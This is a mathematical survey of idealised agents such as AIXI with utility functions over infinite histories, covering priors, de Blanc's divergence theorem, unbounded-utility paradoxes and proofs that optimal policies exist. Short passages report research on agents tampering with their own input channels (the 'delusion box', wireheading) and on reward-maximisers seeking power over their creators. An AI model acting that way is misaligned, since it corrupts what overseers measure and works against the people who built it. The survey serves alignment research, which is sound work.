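# Agents with a Utility Function over Infinite Histories and a Prior over Environments

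## Histories, environments, priors and policies

An agent with a utility function over infinite histories and a prior over environments is an idealised decision-maker from decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence. It takes actions and receives observations forever, in a world it does not know at first. Before it starts, it assigns a probability to each way the world might work, and these probabilities are its prior. Its utility function assigns a number to every infinite course of events. The agent follows the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each course of events under that plan.

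Nobody can build this agent in full generality, because no computer can do its calculations. Theorists use it as a standard because it defines the best behaviour for given goals and initial beliefs. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Much of the interest is in cases where the definition fails. Some utility functions have no expected value, and some allow no best plan. An agent can also follow its best plan exactly and still do badly in its actual environment.

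### Actions, observations and histories

Let A be a finite set of actions and O a finite set of observations. At each step t = 1, 2, 3, …, the agent takes an action aₜ from A and then receives an observation oₜ from O. A history of length n is a finite sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, and the empty history has length 0. An infinite history is a sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂… that never ends.

With two actions and two observations, there are 4 histories of length one, 16 of length two and 4ⁿ of length n. One could list all the finite histories, shortest first, but not the infinite ones, since Cantor's diagonal argument shows that any list of them leaves some out. A probability distribution over infinite histories therefore cannot give each of them positive probability, so the construction below has to use a different method.

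A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after every history h. An environment μ gives the probability μ(o | h, a) of each observation o after history h and action a. Either may be deterministic, assigning probability 1 to a single action or observation in each case.

Both rules can depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, the environment could be a lock that opens on the third correct attempt, or a person who remembers an insult. Most of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards, simplifies the problem by assuming the Markov property, which means that the next observation depends only on a current state and the latest action. The general theory does not make this assumption because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, an agent meant to succeed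 across a vast range of environments cannot rely on such simplifications.

Most of what follows uses a small example based on an environment of Hutter's. There are two actions, left and right, and two observations, heaven and hell. In environment L, an agent whose first action is left observes heaven forever, and one whose first action is right observes hell forever. Later actions have no effect. Environment R is the same, but with left and right swapped.

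### From two rules to one distribution

Once a policy and an environment are both on the table, the probability of any finite history follows by multiplication. This is the chain rule:

P(a₁o₁…aₙoₙ) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · … up to step n.

Let π(h) be the product of the policy's factors along the history h, and let μ(h) be the product of the environment's factors. Then P(h) = π(h) · μ(h).

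*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives an example with actions a and b and observations 0 and 1. Whatever the agent does, the environment produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The environment therefore contributes a factor of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 to the probability of the history a1a0b1. If the agent's policy is certain to pick those actions, the history has probability 0.128. If the agent tosses a fair coin between a and b at every step, the policy contributes a further factor of ½ × ½ × ½, and the history has probability 0.016.

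These numbers fit together across lengths. Take any history h and add up the probabilities of all its one-step continuations: the sum is P(h) again, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1 and so do the environment's. That consistency is what makes the step to infinity possible. For each finite history h, consider the set of all infinite histories that begin with h. Mathematicians call it a cylinder set. Give it the probability P(h). A standard result of measure theory, Carathéodory's extension theorem, then supplies exactly one probability distribution over infinite histories that agrees with all these values. (The theorem also demands that the probabilities add up when a cylinder splits into infinitely many smaller cylinders. With finite A and O no such split exists, so the demand costs nothing.)

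The extended distribution assigns probabilities to events that no finite history can confirm, such as a 0 never appearing in Hibbard's environment. The probability that no 0 appears in the first ten steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and for the first fifty steps it is about 0.000014. If a 0 never appears, then none appears in the first n steps, for any n. The probability of this event is therefore at most 0.8ⁿ for every n, so it must be 0.

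Suppose the agent in the heaven-and-hell example goes left with probability p at the first step and always goes left afterwards. In environment L, the distribution over infinite histories then assigns probability p to the history that is all heaven and 1 − p to the history that is all hell.

### The utility function

A utility function u assigns a real number to each infinite history. The expected utility of a policy in an environment is the average of u under the distribution over histories that the two generate together.

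Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the sequence of actions and observations is all the information an agent has about an outcome, so histories are the most general outcomes it could distinguish. This is a reason to define utility over histories rather than over states of the world or sums of money. One can dispute this, since people plainly care about things they will never observe, but it is a very simple starting point.

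For the example, let rₜ be 1 if the agent observes heaven at step t and 0 if it observes hell. Choose a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of reward shrinks at each step, and set

u = (1 − γ) · (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

The factor in front keeps utility between 0 and 1. For any γ, heaven forever has utility 1 and hell forever has utility 0. Ten steps of heaven followed by hell forever would have utility 1 − γ¹⁰, or about 0.65 if γ is 0.9. Neither L nor R can produce that last history, but u still assigns it a value, because a utility function ranks every infinite history, whether or not the environment allows it.

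### The prior and the mixture environment

The agent does not know its environment, so it needs a prior, which assigns a weight w(ν) to each environment ν in a countable collection so that the weights add up to 1. In the example, w(L) = 0.4 and w(R) = 0.6.

The prior folds the whole collection into a single new environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the usual definition for any countable class, with ξ (the Greek letter xi) as the symbol for this mixture environment. It takes two steps to get there. First, Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights after a history h:

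w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / [the sum of w(ν′) · ν′(h) over all environments ν′ in the collection].

The policy's share π(h) would appear in both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so it cancels. The agent therefore learns from how the world responds to its actions, and never from the bare fact that it took them. Second, the mixture predicts the next observation by averaging the predictions of the separate environments with these up-to-date weights:

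ξ(o | h, a) = the sum of w(ν | h) · ν(o | h, a) over all ν.

Before the first step the posterior is just the prior. If the agent goes left, the mixture gives heaven a probability of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If it goes right, the figure is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Now suppose it went left and observed heaven. The posterior weight of L is (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) = 1, and the agent is certain. All four cases come out just as cleanly:

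| First action | First observation | Probability under the mixture, given the action | Posterior weight of L | Posterior weight of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | heaven | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| left | hell | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| right | heaven | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| right | hell | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

Evidence is usually less decisive. If the first observation were a noisy signal that matched the truth nine times in ten, then observing heaven after going left would give L a posterior weight of (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), about 0.86.

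In the noiseless example, the probability of ten heavens in a row after an opening left is 0.4. The agent is unsure which of two worlds it lives in, but after one observation it knows which, and the original weights of 0.4 and 0.6 no longer apply. An easy mistake is to keep averaging with those weights at every step, as if the world picked heaven or hell afresh each time. That would give a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or roughly one in ten thousand.

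Multiplying the mixture's predictions along a history h cancels the denominators one after another and gives ξ(h) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(h). The same weights carry over to infinite histories, so a policy's expected utility in the mixture is the prior-weighted average of its expected utilities in the separate environments, provided those expectations exist. An agent unsure which of a thousand environments it is in therefore faces the same optimisation problem as an agent certain that its environment is ξ.

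Consequently, the way the mixture is split into hypotheses does not affect expected utility. Suppose L and R are replaced by a single environment that tosses a biased coin at the start, puts heaven on the left with probability 0.4 and on the right with probability 0.6, and keeps it there. The mixture is the same, and so is the best policy. The two descriptions differ only in whether there was a fact the agent could in principle have known beforehand. This difference matters a good deal for regret, which is the expected utility lost by not having known the true environment from the start.

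### The Bayes-optimal policy

A Bayes-optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility under the prior, or equivalently in the mixture environment. Guaranteeing that such a policy exists requires a condition on u.

In the example the whole calculation fits on one line. Let p be the probability that the agent goes right first. Its expected utility is 1 − p in L and p in R, so under the prior it is

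0.4 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p = 0.4 + 0.2p.

This is largest at p = 1, where it equals 0.6, so a Bayes-optimal agent chooses right first. Randomising gives a weighted average of 0.6, the expected utility of right, and 0.4, the expected utility of left. Actions from the second step on don't affect utility, so there are infinitely many Bayes-optimal policies, all of which choose right first. If the prior weights were 0.5 and 0.5, the first action wouldn't matter either, and every policy would have the same expected utility.

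An agent that knew the environment would get a utility of 1. The Bayes-optimal agent gets 0.6 in expectation, because it has a 40 per cent chance of ending up in hell forever. It learns which environment it is in after one step, but by then it is too late to use the knowledge. No policy does well in both environments, because L requires going left first and R requires going right first. A wrong first move is a trap, meaning a mistake that can't be reversed. The Bayes-optimal policy chooses the first move that is more likely to be right.

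### Where the setting comes from

The separation of beliefs from goals is older than the theory of artificial intelligence. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described choice among acts, where an act attaches a consequence to each possible state of the world. In the present setting, policies are the acts, infinite histories are the consequences, and the unknown environment together with its random draws is the state. Since a policy contains a response to every finite history, picking one is a single choice made at the start, even though it is carried out over infinitely many steps. Savage derived a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence from axioms about preference, whereas here whoever specifies the agent writes both down.

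Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent whose prior covers all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a combination of Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction with general reinforcement learning. Each observation contains a number, the reward, and the agent maximises the expected sum of rewards under some scheme of discounting. Its prior is a Solomonoff prior, which gives each environment ν a weight of 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts out 1,024 times less probable. Hibbard relates Hutter's philosophical explanation, which combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations with Occam's advice to favour the simple ones.

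AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for this prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the posterior mixture as a "world model" that AIXI plans with and revises as observations come in. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually halt. For the same reason, the prior has to include programs that stop producing output partway, so its probabilities are semimeasures, which can sum to less than one.

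Rewards are the part of AIXI that people have most wanted to replace. Hibbard points out that in reinforcement learning the environment gives out the rewards, so they are part of the problem, whereas a utility function is part of the agent's definition. The practical worry is that an agent built to maximise a number on its input channel can do so by tampering with the channel. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and argued that several kinds of agent, including reward-maximisers, would choose to use it.

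Hibbard responded with a framework in which utility is a function of the history so far, with values between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises a discounted sum of these values. AIXI is the special case where the function returns the latest reward. He also proposed computing utility from the internal states of the agent's learned environment model, averaging over those states when the history leaves them uncertain. Alex Mennen made a related suggestion in December 2012, with a utility function whose inputs are the program that the world runs on and the agent's entire, possibly infinite, sequence of actions. Changing the form of the utility function does not by itself prevent self-delusion, however. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some utility functions directly favour self-delusion, and one that amounts to "maximise the reward I perceive" is an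 obvious candidate.

Wyeth and Hutter cite both Hibbard and Mennen, and give what they believe is the first rigorous treatment of AIXI with a general class of utility functions. In their treatment, the agent may receive only observations and no rewards. Part of their motive is safety. They think a reward-maximiser would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose, so a goal that a user can specify separately would be useful. Utility functions over infinite histories are also more expressive. They can depend on a pattern across time, such as the tenth observation repeating the first, which no sum of separate rewards for separate observations can capture.

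### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, begun in 2018, starts from agents of this kind and aims at a general mathematical theory of agents. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy intends the theory to be used to analyze rigorously the threats that unaligned AI agents might pose, and to prove formally, under clearly stated assumptions, that a given method of alignment works. Kosoy assumes that intelligence is a natural concept and that natural concepts have useful mathematical theories, unlike the shape of Africa's coastline, to use Kosoy's example. Kosoy also argues for studying agency as a whole instead of only the parts that look relevant to safety. The argument is that if an AI's designers do not understand some aspect of agency, then either the AI lacks that aspect and is probably too weak to protect anyone from a dangerous AI,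 or it has the aspect for reasons nobody understands and is probably misaligned.

The agenda starts from AIXI because it combines the obvious ingredients: Bayesian updating for learning from ignorance, the Solomonoff prior for Occam's razor, and expected utility for making plans. Kosoy lists many problems with AIXI. It is uncomputable, while real agents work under tight limits. It is optimal on average over its prior, which gives no guarantee for any particular environment, especially one that has traps, lies outside the prior, or contains other agents as complex as AIXI itself. Its goals concern only what it observes. Its prior measures how simple the world is as seen through the agent's own inputs and outputs, whereas physicists value simple equations for particles and fields and would find the equations for the colours on someone's retina ugly. AIXI is also a description of an ideal agent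 that provides no way to recognise a real agent or work out what it wants. Kosoy does not count expected utility among the problems, regarding it as well supported by the theories that rest on it, and asks critics for a better alternative or a concrete problem that requires one.

### What a specification has to get right

Specifying an agent of this kind means choosing A, O, u and w, and many choices that look harmless are defective. The checks are ordered roughly from whether the definition is meaningful to whether it is useful.

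1. Expected utility has to exist for every policy. In the heaven-and-hell example it does, since all utilities lie between 0 and 1. With unbounded utilities the average can be infinite or have no value at all.
2. Some policy has to attain the maximum. If waiting one more step always pays better, but waiting forever pays nothing, no policy does.
3. The weighting of early against late steps should leave the agent willing to carry out tomorrow the plan it makes today.
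4. The prior needs a defence, because a different choice of weights can produce a very different agent. If it includes hypotheses that stop predicting, the specification must also settle what utility an interrupted history has.
5. One would like the agent to learn, in the sense that its regret shrinks towards zero as it becomes more patient. The heaven-and-hell agent passes the first three checks without trouble and fails this one outright.
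6. The true environment may not be among the hypotheses, in which case Bayes-optimality under the prior carries no promise about what actually happens.
7. If the goal concerns things the agent never observes, someone has to translate it into a function of histories, or else widen the framework.
8. A best policy that exists on paper may be impossible to compute, or even to approximate in a reasonable time.
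9. Last comes the form of the model. Arguments from coherent preference are supposed to show that a rational agent must maximise some expected utility, and it is a fair question how much they prove, and whether anyone watching the agent's behaviour could tell which utility function it has.

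## Making sure that expected utility is defined

The expected utility of a finite gamble is a finite sum, but over infinite histories the expected value of u is defined only if u is measurable and its positive and negative parts do not both have infinite expectation.

### Which utility functions have an average

Averaging u requires a probability that u exceeds c, for every number c. The distribution over infinite histories gives a probability to each cylinder set and to every set built from them by taking complements and countable unions. A utility function is measurable if, for every number c, the histories with utility above c form a set of this kind.

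This condition rules out very little. A function that is 1 if heaven appears infinitely often and 0 otherwise is measurable, even though no finite history settles its value. A function has to be quite strange to fail the condition. Suppose the observations are fair coin tosses, and two infinite sequences of tosses belong to the same family if they differ in only finitely many places. We pick one representative from each family (the axiom of choice guarantees that this is possible, but gives no rule for doing it). Let u be 1 if a sequence differs from its representative in an even number of places, and 0 if the number is odd. Flipping any single toss turns even into odd, so u = 1 would need to have probability ½, and still ½ after any finite run of tosses. But by a standard theorem, an event that no finite run of tosses makes more or less likely must have probability 0 or 1. No probability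 meets both requirements, so u has no expected value. Authors seldom discuss the condition at length, and *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell, 2023) handles it in footnotes.

The other condition, that the positive part or the negative part of u has a finite average, causes far more trouble. The positive part equals u where u is positive and 0 elsewhere, and the negative part equals −u where u is negative and 0 elsewhere. Expected utility is the average of the positive part minus the average of the negative part. If only one average is infinite, expected utility is +∞ or −∞. If both are infinite, it is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

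Suppose that environment n has prior weight 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and that the agent's policy earns a utility of 2ⁿ there. Each environment contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore +∞. A second policy that earns 2ⁿ + 1 in environment n does better in every environment, but its expected utility is also +∞, so an agent that compares policies by expected utility has no reason to prefer it.

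This is the St. Petersburg gamble, which grew out of a problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Gabriel Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less to people the more they have. That works if the prizes are 2ⁿ units of money, but larger money prizes bring the problem back. The answer doesn't apply to prizes in units of utility, because an extra unit of utility is worth the same however much one has.

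Next, let environment n pay (−2)ⁿ. The contributions are −1, +1, −1, +1, …, and the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. Taking two positive terms for each negative one sends the total to +∞ instead. The order 1, 2, 3, … is only a numbering of the environments, such as the alphabetical order of their programs in some programming language, and the agent's beliefs and goals give no reason to prefer it. Even a sum that converges can depend on the order. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised in 2004, the contributions are 1, −½, ⅓, −¼, …. They add up to about 0.69 in this order, but reordering them can give any other total.

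### De Blanc's theorem

Both sets of payoffs were chosen to make the expected utility diverge. If the payoff in environment n were n instead of 2ⁿ, the expected utility would be 2. But under a prior like AIXI's, slower growth does not prevent divergence, as Peter de Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009).

The theorem has three assumptions.

1. The prior gives positive probability to every computable deterministic environment, and some program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's own program. Weights that halve with each extra bit of program length satisfy this.
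2. Utility is "computably unbounded from above". That is, some program can look at certain finite strings of observations and certify that every continuation has utility of at least m, and it can do so for arbitrarily large m.
3. Utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption, and compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves.

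Therefore, every policy's expected utility is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, expected utility is undefined for every policy.

The proof uses environments whose payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink. For any program k that prints a number m and halts, there is an environment that runs k, searches for a string of observations certified to be worth at least m, and shows the agent that string whatever the agent does. The program for this environment is only slightly longer than k, so its prior weight is only slightly smaller than that of a program of k's length.

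Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, because a program that computed an upper bound on B could be used to print a number larger than B's definition permits. The lower bounds on the prior weights are computable, so their reciprocals are too. So for infinitely many n, the payoff B(n) is larger than one divided by the weight of the environment that delivers it. For each such n, weight times utility is at least 1, and infinitely many such terms cannot add up to a finite total.

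Experience does not help the agent either, because the construction can begin by reproducing everything the agent has observed so far, and an environment that assigned the data probability 1 never loses weight when the agent updates.

For a concrete case, count the steps of heaven before the first hell, call the count n, and let utility be log log (n + 3), or 0 if hell never comes. A trillion steps of heaven are worth only about 3.3. Under such a prior, every policy still has infinite expected utility, because some short programs print numbers so large that even two logarithms leave them enormous. (This function is not continuous, since ever longer runs of heaven do not approach the value of endless heaven. With finitely many actions and observations, every continuous utility function is bounded, so the theorem cannot touch it.)

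### Why the axioms of preference resist unbounded utility

Savage's axioms about preference also permit only bounded utility functions, so the trouble does not come only from AIXI's prior. Savage had not foreseen this when he proposed the axioms. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, credits the discovery to Peter Fishburn and Savage.

The argument uses only two gambles. Savage requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states. If utility is unbounded, one of these acts is a St. Petersburg gamble, S. It is better than any single consequence, because for every n it is better than the same game cut off after n tosses, which is worth n. Let S⁺ be the same gamble as S with its smallest prize raised from 2 to 3. Savage's axiom P7 implies that if one act is at least as good as every consequence of another,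 it is at least as good as the other act. S and S⁺ are each better than every consequence of the other, so they must be equally good. But S⁺ must also be better than S, because it pays more half of the time and never pays less.

Wakker attributes the bound on utility in Savage's theorem to the requirement that the agent rank every act, and proves a version that drops this requirement and allows unbounded utility. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) had already given axioms for a restricted set of gambles, all with finite expectations. *Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay, compares gambles without finite expectations to functions that have no integral, which mathematicians accept without bounding the real numbers to get rid of them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Savage's axioms show that utility must be bounded, but it does little for an agent with a universal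 prior, because de Blanc's theorem implies that all of the agent's policies are gambles that these theories leave out.

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function, or even that preferences are complete or transitive. Suppose there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, measured from a baseline of nothing. A lottery gives nothing with probability ½, the first prize with probability ¼, the second with probability ⅛, and so on. Now suppose we replace "nothing" with a coin toss between nothing and the first prize, the first prize with a coin toss between nothing and the second, and so on. Each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better. But the new lottery gives nothing with probability ½, the first prize with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, the second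 with probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and so on, exactly as the original does. The lottery would therefore have to be better than itself, which is a contradiction.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, an even weaker principle fails. An example is a gamble with payoffs 1, −3, 9, −27, … and probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …, whose terms contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, … to the expected utility. Pairing the terms from the start makes every pair negative, so the gamble looks like a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing. Setting the first term aside and pairing the rest makes every piece positive, so the same gamble also looks like a mixture of gambles that are all better than nothing.

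An agent with such preferences can also act against its own interests. In an example from *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020), Lin values money without limit and holds a St. Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St. Petersburg game and add $100. Lin spends $50 on a ride to make the trade, and on arrival learns that the stranger's ticket has paid out $16. Her own ticket is still undecided and is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid. Lin violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which says that if a question has countably many possible answers, and an agent would prefer one option to another given each of them, then it should prefer that option before hearing the answer. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting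 this principle with finitely many answers carry over to infinitely many.

### Ways out and their costs

One response is to keep utility unbounded and choose a prior that makes very large utilities sufficiently unlikely. If environment n has weight 3 × 4⁻ⁿ and gives utility 2ⁿ, expected utility is 3. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a similar argument in 1965, saying that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, since nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that the chance of being paid must shrink fast enough as the prize grows. If a prize of 2ⁿ is won with probability 2⁻ⁿ but then paid only with probability 1/n, the contributions are 1, ½, ⅓, …, which still sum to infinity.

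Choosing the prior to make expected utility finite makes beliefs depend on values. De Blanc's theorem implies that the prior must either leave out some computable environments or give them weights so small that they have no computable lower bound. It must do this for exactly the environments where utilities are most extreme, so two agents with the same evidence but different goals would need different priors. Even then, any positive probability of facing a single real St. Petersburg gamble makes the expectation infinite again.

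Another response is to compare policies without giving each one an expected utility. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory takes the difference in utility between two options in each state and averages these differences. The policy that gets 2ⁿ + 1 is then better than the one that gets 2ⁿ by exactly 1. De Blanc's environments also cancel out, because they give the same utility whatever the agent does. But a small change to his construction brings the problem back. If some environments give the huge utility only when the first action is left, and others only when it is right, the average difference between a policy that starts left and one that starts right is ∞ − ∞.

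*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell, 2025) goes further by assuming two principles of symmetry, that doubling all payoffs preserves the ranking of gambles and that reversing their signs reverses it. These principles determine the value of the gamble G that pays (−2)ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Let G′ be G with every payoff multiplied by −2. Then G is the same as a fair coin toss between −2 and G′. If G were better than a sure −½, G′ would be worse than a sure 1, so G would be worse than a fair coin toss between −2 and 1. But that coin toss is worth −½, which is a contradiction. Assuming that G is worse than −½ leads to a contradiction in the same way, so G is worth exactly −½.

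Goodsell proved in earlier work that a complete ranking of gambles with unbounded utility can be consistent if one gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle and accepts behaviour like Lin's. The proof relies on ultrafilters, mathematical objects that exist by a choice principle but nobody can construct explicitly, so it doesn't give an agent a ranking it could use. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that under another approach, two gambles with the same probabilities of the same prizes cannot always be equally good.

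The simplest response is to bound the utility function. If u always lies between −M and M, so does its expected value under any prior and policy. Learning theorists commonly do this. For example, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* requires bounded losses to avoid St. Petersburg cases.

The objection to bounding utility is that it distorts what the agent values. Suppose n years of happy life have utility n/(n + 100), which never reaches 1. A coin toss between 1 year and 10,000 years has an expected utility of 0.50000, and a coin toss between 0 years and 1,000,000 years has 0.49995. The agent therefore prefers the first toss, giving up an even chance of 990,000 extra years for an even chance of one extra year. Goodsell makes the same point with lives. Once enough people are safe, an agent with bounded utility would rather give one person a chocolate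 bar than save another 99 times as many people. Raising the bound only makes the problem appear at larger numbers, and an agent with a very high bound will give up near-certain goods for tiny chances of enormous ones. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, add that a bound can make the best choice depend on events in remote regions of space and time that the agent cannot affect.

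Russell and Isaacs take such cases seriously and say they are not sure what to think. They also show that the Countable Sure Thing Principle doesn't strictly require a bounded real-valued utility function, since an agent may instead rank outcomes by a list of bounded numbers, looking at the second number only to break ties in the first. This allows some goods to be infinitely better than others, but it doesn't help someone who wants more years of life without limit.

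However, if an agent with a universal prior has an unbounded utility function of the kind de Blanc describes, expected utility gives it no reason to choose a policy that leads to a million happy years over one that leads to none. Replacing a bounded utility function with one of this kind therefore doesn't make the agent give a million years their full weight.

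## Making sure that a best policy exists

Bounding the utility function gives every policy an expected utility, but there may still be no policy with the highest one. Wyeth and Hutter warn of this with an example in which an agent may press a button once, at any step it likes. Pressing at step t yields a utility of 1 − 1/t, and never pressing yields 0. The agent clearly ought to press at some point, but whichever step it picks, the next one would have been better. Randomising over steps does not help, because any policy has some expected utility v below 1, and pressing at any step later than 1/(1 − v) beats it.

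The utilities of the policies "press at step 1", "press at step 2", and so on increase towards 1. The policies themselves converge to the policy that never presses, which has utility 0, because at any given step all but finitely many of them are still waiting.

A discount factor removes the problem. Let pressing at step t yield γᵗ(1 − 1/t) instead, with γ = 0.9.

| Step of pressing | Utility without discounting | Utility with γ = 0.9 |
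|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.492 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.472 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.443 |

The best step is 4, worth about 0.49. Waiting from step t to step t + 1 increases the value only while t is less than 1/√(1 − γ), which is about 3.2 here. With γ = 0.999, the best step is 32, worth about 0.94. The best step gets later as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 1 there is no best step. Whether or not anyone ought to care less about later rewards, the discount helps here because it makes pressing very late worth almost the same as never pressing.

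### Continuous utility functions

Two infinite histories count as close if they agree for a long time from the start. One way to measure the distance between them is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the first step at which they differ. Histories that differ at step 1 are ½ apart, and histories that first differ at step 10 are about 0.001 apart, even if they differ at every later step. Mathematicians call this notion of closeness the product topology.

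A utility function u is continuous if, for every infinite history h and every ε > 0, there is a number n such that every history that agrees with h for the first n steps has a utility within ε of u(h). In Wyeth and Hutter's formulation, the highest and lowest utilities still possible must both converge to u(h) as h unfolds.

The discounted sum of rewards in the heaven-and-hell example meets this condition. After n steps, the remaining rewards can change the total by at most γⁿ. The first 44 steps therefore determine utility to within 0.01 when γ = 0.9, and the first 459 do when γ = 0.99. The undiscounted button example fails the condition at only one history, where the agent never presses. That history has utility 0, but another history matches it for a million steps, after which the agent presses at the next step and gets more than 0.999999. If never pressing had utility 1, the function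 would be continuous, and never pressing would be the best policy.

The definition lets n depend on the history, but with finitely many actions and observations, one n works for all histories. For a fixed ε, a finite history is unsettled if two of its infinite continuations differ in utility by more than ε. Every initial part of an unsettled history is also unsettled. Suppose there are unsettled histories of every length. Only finitely many first steps are possible, so at least one must begin unsettled histories of every length. The same reasoning gives a second step after it, then a third, and so on. The result is an infinite history whose initial parts are all unsettled, and u cannot be continuous there. So beyond some length n, no history is unsettled.

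It follows that an agent with a continuous utility function can ignore everything after some fixed step n and misjudge utility by at most ε. Such functions are also always bounded, because their values lie within ε of finitely many numbers. This reasoning relies on the set of possible observations being finite. If the first observation could be any whole number k, and utility were the reward at step k + 1, the function would be continuous, but no single n would work for every k.

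### From continuity to a best policy

The usual existence proof first shows that the space of policies is compact, meaning that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. A policy consists of a list of action probabilities for each finite history, and the finite histories can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …. In any infinite sequence of policies, the probabilities assigned after history 1 all lie between 0 and 1, so some subsequence has probabilities that converge there. That subsequence has a further subsequence whose probabilities also converge after history 2, and the same step can be repeated for each later history. The diagonal sequence, made of the first member of the first subsequence, the second member of the second, and so on, converges after every history, and the limits are themselves the probabilities of a policy.

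Next, expected utility is continuous in the policy, meaning that a small enough change to the policy changes its expected utility only slightly. For any ε > 0, there is an n such that the first n steps determine u to within ε. Let uₙ be a utility function that depends only on those steps and gives each history of length n the utility of some chosen continuation. Replacing u with uₙ changes the expected utility of any policy by at most ε. The expected value of uₙ is a finite sum with one term for each history of length n, and each term is a fixed utility multiplied by n of the policy's probabilities and n of the environment's. If a sequence of policies converges, each of these terms converges, and so does their sum. The expected values of u along the sequence therefore differ from the expected value at the limit by at most 2ε plus an amount that shrinks to zero. This holds for every ε, so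 they converge to the expected value at the limit.

Finally, let V be the least upper bound on the expected utilities of all policies. For each positive integer n, some policy has expected utility within 1/n of V. By compactness, a subsequence of these policies converges to a limit policy, and by continuity the limit policy has expected utility V, so no policy does better. When the environment is the mixture ξ, this limit policy is Bayes-optimal.

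The second part of the proof fails in the undiscounted button problem, because the near-best policies converge to a policy that gets utility 0, even though their own utilities approach 1.

Wyeth and Hutter use compactness and continuity to show that their version of AIXI is well defined. They also note that at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. A randomised policy is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random, so its expected utility is an average over deterministic policies, and one of them must do at least as well as that average.

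### A weaker condition

The last part of the proof only needs the limit policy to be no worse than the policies approaching it, so the limit can be strictly better. For example, if never pressing the undiscounted button were worth 2, the utility function would jump upwards at that history, and never pressing would be the best policy.

A function with no downward jumps of this kind is upper semicontinuous: for every history h and every ε > 0, all histories that agree with h for long enough have a utility of at most u(h) + ε. If the utility function is also bounded, a best policy exists. Let ūₙ be the highest utility still possible after the first n steps of a history. ūₙ is never below u, and its expected value is continuous in the policy because it depends on only n steps. Suppose a sequence of policies converges to a policy π and their expected utilities approach V. Then the expected value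 of ūₙ under π is at least V for every n. As n grows, ūₙ falls towards u on every history, so its expected value under π falls towards the expected value of u, which must therefore also be at least V, making π a best policy.

This makes "never" goals easier to handle than "eventually" goals. Let u be 1 if the agent never observes hell, and 0 otherwise. This function is upper semicontinuous, so a best policy exists in every environment. It is not continuous, because a history of pure heaven has utility 1 but agrees for arbitrarily many steps with histories that have utility 0. Now let u be 1 if the agent observes heaven at least once, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the environment shows hell until the agent presses a button, and the first press, at step t, brings heaven with probability 1 − 1/t and otherwise hell forever. Then no policy is best, as in the original button problem.

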